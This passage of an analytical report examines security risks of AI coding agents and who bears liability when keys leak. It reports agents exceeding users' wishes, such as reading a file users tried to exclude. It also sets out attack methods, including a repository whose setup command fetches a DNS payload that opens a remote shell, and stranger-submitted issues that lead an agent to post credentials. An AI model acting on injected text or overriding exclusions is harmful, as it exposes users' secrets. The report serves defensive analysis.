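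Misuse is different because it uses authority that the agent needs for its job. If an agent is allowed to reply to strangers, a stranger can try to influence the reply. Narrowing the agent's permissions reduces the possible damage, but eliminating it would mean removing the function. The same limit applies to human employees, although they usually handle fewer requests and may notice a strange one.

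A few jobs require the agent to handle secrets directly. An agent that searches code for leaked passwords has to read the passwords it finds, so a proxy can't hide them. The owner can still keep strangers' instructions out, or send the results only to a trusted person. Exposure would be inherent only if the job required the agent to read secrets, accept text from strangers and write freely to the public, all in the same process. Sorting issues and most coding work don't require that combination.

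## Can users and administrators carry the risk left to them?

Vendors expect the people who install their agents to do much of the work of keeping untrusted text away from secrets. They put warnings in documentation, ask users to approve actions, ask whether they trust a folder, and leave risky features off by default. Each measure protects users only if they have the knowledge it assumes and act on it, and there is now some evidence of how often they do.

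### What the vendors ask

Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." It also advises them to run scripts in virtual machines and to avoid feeding untrusted content directly to Claude, and warns that "no system is completely immune to all attacks". To follow this advice, users have to recognise untrusted content. This is easy with a stranger's pull request but harder with a software library's documentation or a server's error message, because the agent may read these without the user ever seeing them.

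OpenAI relies more on settings that people can turn on or off. According to its *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default. OpenAI puts an "Elevated risk" label on features such as network access, and says people should turn them on only if "they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks".

To meet that condition, a user has to know which secrets a task can reach and which websites an attacker could use to extract them. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises permitting only the necessary domains and says to "always review Codex's outputs and work log". Reviewing the log can reveal a theft only after it has happened. Choosing safe domains is also difficult. PromptArmor reports that OpenAI's own preset list, "Common Dependencies", includes several routes for sending data out, and that published attacks through them still work. A user who writes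 a list from scratch is unlikely to do better.

Microsoft warns that for agents on CI runners, "prompt construction, tool permissions, and runtime isolation become part of the security perimeter". A maintainer who only wants to label issues therefore has to design a secure system. Cline's maintainers limited their agent's permissions but overlooked the shared cache.

Many coding agents also ask whether the user trusts a folder when they first open it. Check Point Research notes that Claude Code loads some settings from a file inside the project, and anyone who can commit to the project can change that file. Those settings may trigger actions that users don't expect. To give an informed answer, a user would have to read the file, know what each setting does, and check again after every update. Anthropic's published approval rates cover commands and plans but not this trust prompt.

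### How well people review commands

Users approve 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention by itself, since most commands are safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything without reading it.

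The same August article describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about approvals.

The testers caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Their catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which checks risky actions automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

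Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. The testers lost nothing if they made a mistake, so developers might be more careful with their own databases. Even so, the result matches an ironPeak post by someone "who thinks about security for a living". The author glanced at each prompt for half a second before allowing the command, and later found database passwords and API keys in a file of approved commands that had been committed to the project's Git history.

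Many users also reduce the number of permission prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### A repository that looks harmless

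The testers missed commands that were clearly dangerous. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated an attack in which the command looks routine. They published it through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. A developer downloads an unfamiliar project and asks Claude Code to get it running:

1. Claude Code reads the setup notes and installs the packages they list.
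2. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error message that names a setup command.
3. It runs that command, which starts a script from the repository.
4. The script looks up a text record in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, and runs whatever the record contains.

The attacker controls the record, which in this case opened a remote command line with the developer's privileges. The attacker could then read every key in the developer's environment. The developer's screen showed two ordinary lines about setup.

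This attack involves indirect prompt injection, but the hostile text never conflicts with the developer's request. Running the setup command is the obvious way to do what the developer asked, and a person following the same notes by hand would have lost the same keys.

Reading the command before approving it would not have helped much. The developer would have needed to open the package, find the script and notice that it runs the result of a DNS lookup. Hall and Engelbrecht say every file passes review, which is slightly overstated, because an experienced reader could object to the line that runs the result. But nobody could tell from the repository what command the lookup would return, and the attacker could change it at any time.

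Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will run, including any scripts and anything those scripts fetch. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code. Running the project in a virtual machine that holds no credentials would have protected the keys even if the developer had noticed nothing. Codex's default network block would probably have stopped the lookup, but installing packages often requires network access, so the developer might already have turned the block off.

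### The excluded file

Developers often keep a project's passwords and keys in a file named `.env`. In a January 2026 case that involved no prompt injection, reporters for The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* tried to keep Claude Code from reading that file. They listed `.env` in another file, `.claudeignore`, as Claude itself had recommended. When they then asked Claude Code to read `.env`, it did.

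Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* instead tells users to exclude sensitive files with a "deny" rule, which worked when The Register tried it. But absolute paths in the rule need two slashes at the start, where most users would type one. jankovd's *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets* also found that a rule against the file-reading tool does not cover shell commands, which offer many other ways to read a file. Its remedy was to use a sandbox as well.

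A user therefore had to know that Claude's advice was wrong, where to find the real setting, how to write the path, and that shell commands need a separate restriction. In April, eve.gd (2026) described technically skilled colleagues who were still trading suggestions about how to restrict the agent. They had already tried putting instructions in the project files the agent reads.

When the agent reads `.env`, the file's contents go to Anthropic's servers, where the model runs, but not to an attacker. The Register notes that an injected instruction could then lead the agent to share them. Anthropic could prevent confusion about how to exclude files by supporting one method across all its tools and making sure Claude recommends it.

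### Passwords saved by "don't ask again"

The leak that the security company Apiiro reported in November 2026 also involves no prompt injection. When a user answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code can save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project folder.

The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub. Of those, 1,122 contained a total of 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, but one company confirmed that its key had been live. Lakera had earlier found the same problem in published npm packages, where 33 of 428 such files contained credentials.

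Claude Code tries to prevent this by adding the file to a list that Git ignores on the user's computer. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) explains that this fails if the folder becomes a Git repository only later, if someone copies the project to another computer, or if the repository already includes the file. To avoid the leak, a user would have to know where the file is, that the click stores the whole command in it, and that the ignore list applies only on their own computer.

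Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied that the file is "meant to stay local" and that users must have created and committed these copies by hand, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Apiiro's data casts doubt on the second claim, because in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit that listed Claude as a co-author had changed the file.

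Cherny also recommended secret scanning and auto mode. Scanning would help, but neither of two common scanners found the secrets in 215 of the 1,122 files (19%). When a reader pointed out that auto mode can also prompt the user about a sensitive command and save the answer, Cherny replied "good catch". Anthropic is considering a basic secret scan within Claude Code.

Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code stores the full command in a project file by default. That suggests a vendor can offer standing approvals without this exposure.

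### Owners who never hear of the problem

A Claude Code user reported the saved secrets to Anthropic in August 2025. A bot closed the report in January 2026 after 60 days without activity, and Apiiro says three later reports also received no reply. By the time Apiiro published its findings, the file had been in half of the affected repositories for at least 217 days, probably without many of the owners knowing.

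Administrators have a similar problem with old versions. Suppose a company set its GitHub workflow to use a version of Claude Code from before May 2026, when Anthropic fixed the file-reading flaw that Microsoft had found. The workflow still labels issues correctly, so nobody has a reason to look at it. Without a CVE, the company's scanner wouldn't flag the old version, so an administrator would have to read the release notes, recognise the security fix and remember which workflows use it.

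A warning added to documentation, as happened after the Comment and Control attack, is even easier to miss. The attack may also leave few visible traces. ThreatCluster notes that after stealing the secrets, an attacker can change the pull request's title back to an innocent one, close the request and delete the agent's comment.

### What only the deployer knows

Vendors have good reason to leave some of the work to deployers, since only the deployer knows which secrets and which strangers' text are present in the same workflow. Anthropic had no obvious way to know about Cline's shared cache. The same agent and settings would have been much less dangerous in a project that published nothing.

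Auto mode also depends on this kind of knowledge. By default, it trusts only the repository the user is working in. A company has to specify which servers and storage accounts are its own before auto mode can distinguish an internal backup from a leak.

Administrators can also make changes that a vendor cannot, such as removing a token from a workflow, separating two caches or preventing employees from loosening the settings. Pluto Security's *Securing OpenAI Codex* notes that Codex users can choose broader permissions unless an administrator enforces limits. The argument for shared responsibility is therefore stronger for a company with a security team than for a volunteer who maintains a project in their spare time.

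### What one default can change

The best choice is sometimes nearly the same for every deployer. Few users would want a database password saved in a project's settings file, and Anthropic could stop this for everyone with one change. A safer default also protects people who never read the documentation.

A default can change within months, as Anthropic's did for Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called asking about every file change and command a "safe default". From 14 August, after the experiment with testers, new sessions on several plans started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code runs when nobody is present to answer a prompt, and recent versions then deny any action that needs approval unless the owner has allowed it in advance or chosen another mode.

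Defaults don't prevent every failure. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In a later test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against auto mode, but Anthropic still recommends that people review changes to important systems themselves.

People may also switch off a default that interrupts them too often, as they seem to have done in a quarter of Claude Code sessions. A default does not reach everyone at once, either. Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers so that administrators could review it, and in late October the company was still promising to email them before making it the default.

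### Who can prevent each loss most cheaply

The vendor can usually prevent a loss most cheaply when the same fix suits every user, but the deployer is better placed to do so when the fix depends on what a particular workflow contains.

| Loss | Injection involved? | Who can prevent it most cheaply | How |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An approved command saves a password | No | Vendor | Remove secrets before saving, or store the file outside the project |
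| The agent reads a file the user tried to exclude | No | Vendor | Provide one exclusion method that covers every tool |
| An unfamiliar repository opens a remote command line | Yes | Vendor and developer | The vendor isolates setup commands by default; the developer keeps credentials out of that environment |
| A stranger's issue leads to a publishing token | Yes | Project owner | Separate the workflows and remove unneeded credentials |
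| An old version keeps a known flaw | Sometimes | Vendor, then administrator | The vendor publishes an advisory; the administrator updates |
| A leaked key keeps working | Sometimes | The key's owner | Cancel the key |

The owner of a leaked key usually has to cancel it, even if someone else caused the leak. Deleting the file that contained the key is not enough. Apiiro found 734 more secrets that remained only in older versions of the settings file, and 211 copies of affected repositories that still contained the same secrets as the originals. It advises owners to replace every credential the file has ever contained before they start cleaning up.

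## Who is liable when a key is stolen?

Cancelling a stolen key stops further losses, but someone still has to pay for what the thief has already done. The thief owes that money in principle, but the key's owner often can't identify the thief. The owner can then absorb the loss or try to recover some of it from the company that supplied the agent. Their contract largely determines how much that company could owe.

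### Which contract applies

An agent's legal terms can depend on how the user pays for it. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms on Team and Enterprise plans or through an API key. An American volunteer who runs the agent with an API key for a free project may therefore be on the commercial terms, which Anthropic describes as "not for consumer use".

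Europeans may be treated differently. Customers in Europe contract with Anthropic's Irish company, and an October 2025 version of that company's *Consumer Terms of Service* covers API keys "when used by individuals".

OpenAI also has separate terms for individuals and for businesses and API customers. GitHub's *Customer Terms* place a company that buys GitHub through Microsoft under its Microsoft agreement instead of GitHub's general terms.

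Few users are likely to know which terms they have accepted. Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and co-authors (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's position. They note that people generally don't understand such terms well and raise new concerns about how the services assign responsibility and liability.

### Whose action was it?

For individuals in the United States, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for "all Actions", defined as steps that the service takes on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, similarly make the user responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do and share. The user is also responsible for supervising these features, which includes setting limits and reviewing their actions.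 It is unclear whether this rule covers Codex, since the separate Codex clause deals only with software licences.

GitHub has a comparable rule for machine accounts, which exist only to run automated tasks. Several people may direct such an account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

A user whose agent followed a stranger's instructions could argue that the agent was not acting on their behalf. Anthropic's consumer definition offers some support, because it covers actions "based on your Inputs", and the user did not write the hostile text. But the user assigned the task that led the agent to read that text, so Anthropic could argue that the action was still based on the user's input.

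The argument is harder to make under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. They define inputs as anything the customer or its users submit to the service. When a harness puts a stranger's issue into a prompt, the customer's software submits it. The hostile text therefore probably counts as the customer's input, even though the customer never saw it. The customer is also responsible for all activity under its account.

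### How much the vendor would pay

Vendors limit their liability by excluding certain kinds of loss, usually "indirect" or "consequential" ones such as lost profits, and by capping the total for everything else. Beta features often have lower limits. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a separate cap for business customers who use beta features.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals in the United States, and its *Europe Terms of Use* apply to those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic's European consumer terms have changed over time, and the figure below comes from the version dated 28 September 2025. The OpenAI business terms are from its May 2025 services agreement, but a newer one took effect in January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes the same exclusion of indirect losses from the newer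 agreement, and the page's machine-written summary gives the same 12-month cap.

| Contract | Cap on the vendor's liability |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, business | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, business, beta features | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
| OpenAI, business | Payments in the previous 12 months; no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Anthropic, US consumers | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
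| OpenAI, US individuals | 12 months' payments for the service or $100, whichever is more |
| Anthropic, European consumers | Six months' payments or €100, whichever is more, with exceptions required by law |
| OpenAI, European consumers | No fixed amount |

Someone in the United States who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI, however much the stolen key cost them. They would still have to show that the vendor was legally at fault.

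Anthropic's liability cap for business customers covers negligence and strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The cap applies even if Anthropic could have foreseen the loss. OpenAI's business agreement is somewhat more generous. OpenAI promises that its services will work materially as its documentation describes. If it breaches its own security commitments or its duty of confidentiality, the customer can also claim indirect losses, but the total cap still applies.

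OpenAI's promise about its documentation makes the classification of a flaw legally relevant. If the documentation describes a filter that keeps credentials away from the agent's commands, and the filter fails, the customer has a plausible claim that OpenAI broke its promise. If the documentation instead warns that injected text may expose those credentials, the same theft doesn't break the promise. Anthropic's commercial terms contain no equivalent promise, so even an obvious bug would not give the customer this claim.

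European consumers have stronger rights. OpenAI promises them reasonable skill and care, and accepts responsibility for losses it causes that were reasonably foreseeable when they agreed to the terms. OpenAI has publicly described prompt injection as unlikely to ever be fully solved, which would help a consumer argue that the theft of a key was foreseeable. OpenAI could reply that the attacker caused the loss. But someone who uses the same account for work falls under a business addendum, which restores a liability cap of 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is more.

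Anthropic's September 2025 terms for European consumers prohibit business use and exclude liability for lost business and profits. They preserve the consumer's statutory right to a service of satisfactory quality, and the liability cap does not limit that right.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and losses. The AI vendors' indemnities for business customers mainly cover intellectual property claims. If an author sues a company because Claude's output copied a book, for example, Anthropic may have to defend the company, but it has no such duty when an agent leaks a password.

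GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended indemnity protection to preview features and removed the liability cap on that protection. It covers companies with a GitHub customer agreement or a Microsoft volume licence, but not individual users. Even a broad indemnity does little to help with a cloud bill, because it covers other people's claims against the customer, not the customer's own costs.

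Customers also owe indemnities to vendors. A business customer must defend Anthropic against outside claims "related to" the customer's inputs. Suppose an issue containing a prompt injection leads an agent to publish a database password, and people whose data is in the database sue Anthropic. Anthropic could argue that the issue was the customer's input and ask the customer to pay for its defence. The indemnity excludes claims that arise from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law, but it has no exception for ordinary negligence. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the customer could owe Anthropic far more than Anthropic could owe the customer for the theft.

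Anthropic also requires individual consumers in the United States to indemnify it, including for losses related to the agent's actions. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for products with digital elements. These include installed software and any remote processing by the manufacturer that the software needs to work. A coding agent that runs on a developer's computer and relies on its vendor's model would probably qualify. The Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

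The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition contains no exception for behaviour the manufacturer intended. A vendor therefore cannot take an exposure outside the Act by calling it "by design", because a product can be susceptible to an attack while working as its developers planned.

A better defence is that the weakness lies outside the vendor's product. In the Cline attack, Anthropic could argue that the dangerous weakness was the shared cache in Cline's own workflows. This defence would be much weaker for the Copilot leak, because GitHub had built both the filter and the process that held the credentials.

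Under the timetable in the 2024 text, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, including those in products already on sale. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. The manufacturer then has to:

1. send an early warning to the national response team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation;
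2. provide a fuller notification within 72 hours;
3. submit a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

The vendor also has to inform affected users. Comment and Control would not have triggered these duties even if they had been in force in April, since Guan reported only demonstrations. If a thief used the same method today, the vendor could not avoid reporting it just by declining to assign a CVE.

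The Act's design requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of a risk assessment. Read literally, the rule on vulnerabilities could exclude every agent that injected text can still mislead. Because the requirements refer to a risk assessment, they could also be read less strictly, as requiring the vendor to limit what a misled agent can do. Under that reading, a vendor would find it hard to justify leaving a key within the agent's reach if a competitor's agent did the same job without that access.

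Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching these duties. The fine does not compensate the owner of the stolen key, but a finding that the manufacturer broke the rules might help the owner in a separate claim.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

A second EU law, the 2024 Product Liability Directive, does provide compensation, but only for a narrow set of losses. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law, so a claim would be brought under a particular country's law.

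Only natural persons can claim, meaning people and not companies. They can claim for:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless it was used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that they did not use professionally.

A company whose cloud key is stolen can't use the Directive to recover the charges the thief runs up. Only natural persons can claim, and the Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss by itself. Copying a key doesn't count as damage to data either, because the key isn't destroyed or corrupted. A consumer is a natural person but would face the other two problems.

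The result changes if the thief uses a consumer's key to delete family photographs from an online account, because the Directive covers the loss of private data. The consumer would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A vendor can't use its contract to exclude or cap this liability. The thief's involvement doesn't reduce what the vendor owes, although the consumer's carelessness can.

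A warning that the agent is vulnerable to injection could therefore help the vendor by lowering what people can reasonably expect. But the Directive also takes account of mandatory security requirements, and a vendor can't lower those with a warning.

### Claims in the United States

American customers depend more on the contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose California law for their US terms. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code voids contract terms that excuse a party from its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. A customer using that section to overcome Anthropic's liability cap would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness.

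Disputes with Anthropic under its commercial terms go to arbitration, as do disputes with OpenAI. Customers also give up the right to join a class action. Individuals can opt out of OpenAI's arbitration rule within 30 days of creating an account, or take a small case to small claims court. For most people, a claim worth at most a few hundred dollars would not justify hiring a lawyer. Arbitration is also usually private, so a customer's win might not set a precedent that others could use.

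A liability cap in a vendor's terms would not bind people who have no contract with the vendor. Developers who installed the unauthorised version of Cline, for example, did not agree to Anthropic's terms by doing so. They would have to base a claim on something other than the contract, such as negligence. American courts generally restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the developers would also have to connect Anthropic's conduct to a theft that passed through Cline's own workflow.

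### One stolen cloud key

Suppose a small American company runs a public project on GitHub and uses Claude Code, through an API key, to sort issues. The company has paid Anthropic $4,000 over the past year. Its CI runner also holds a key to the company's cloud account, which the sorting agent doesn't need. A stranger's issue leads the agent to post that key in a comment. Over a weekend, the thief uses it to rent $60,000 worth of computing.

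**The attacker** is responsible for the whole loss. GitHub's terms make users responsible for the content they post "and any harm resulting from it", and using a stolen key is a crime. But the company may be able to identify only the account that posted the issue.

**The cloud provider** supplied $60,000 worth of computing after its system accepted a valid key. If its contract makes the customer pay for everything done under the account, as Anthropic's does for its own API, the company owes the full amount. The provider may waive some of the bill, but the company can't count on that.

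**The agent vendor** owes nothing unless the company can establish a legal basis for its claim. If it can, Anthropic's cap limits the award to $4,000. Anthropic could also argue that the cloud bill is an indirect loss, and if that argument succeeded, the award would be zero. If the company had been using a beta feature, the cap would be $1,000.

**The repository owner**, the company itself, is left with at least $56,000 of the bill unless the cloud provider waives some of it or an insurer pays. Insurance cover could depend on how the policy defines unauthorised access, because the company authorised the agent that published the key but not the thief who used it.

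The company might argue that the leak was a bug, while the vendor might call it a documented trade-off. Liability depends largely on which of them is right, as the table shows.

| Question | If a protective filter failed | If the vendor had documented the exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owes the cloud bill? | The company | The company |
| Did the vendor break a promise? | Possibly under OpenAI's business terms; Anthropic makes no equivalent promise | Probably not |
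| Was the vendor negligent? | Easier to argue, especially if it knew about the flaw | Harder to argue, because it gave a warning |
| What is the most Anthropic would pay? | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Would the EU's reporting duty apply to a product sold there? | Yes, once there is reliable evidence of the theft | Yes, unless the weakness was only in the company's workflow |
| Could the company use the Product Liability Directive if it were European? | No | No |

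Winning the argument about classification would be worth at most $4,000 to this company, or about 7% of the bill. It would matter more under OpenAI's business agreement, because gross negligence removes the liability cap. A vendor that had known about a simple flaw for months and hadn't fixed it would be easier to accuse of gross negligence than one that had warned customers about a risk it couldn't remove.

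The vendor would also point out that the company left a cloud key on a machine that only had to sort issues, which weakens the company's case even if the filter was defective. The company would have a stronger case if the workflow had needed the key, but the cap would still be $4,000.
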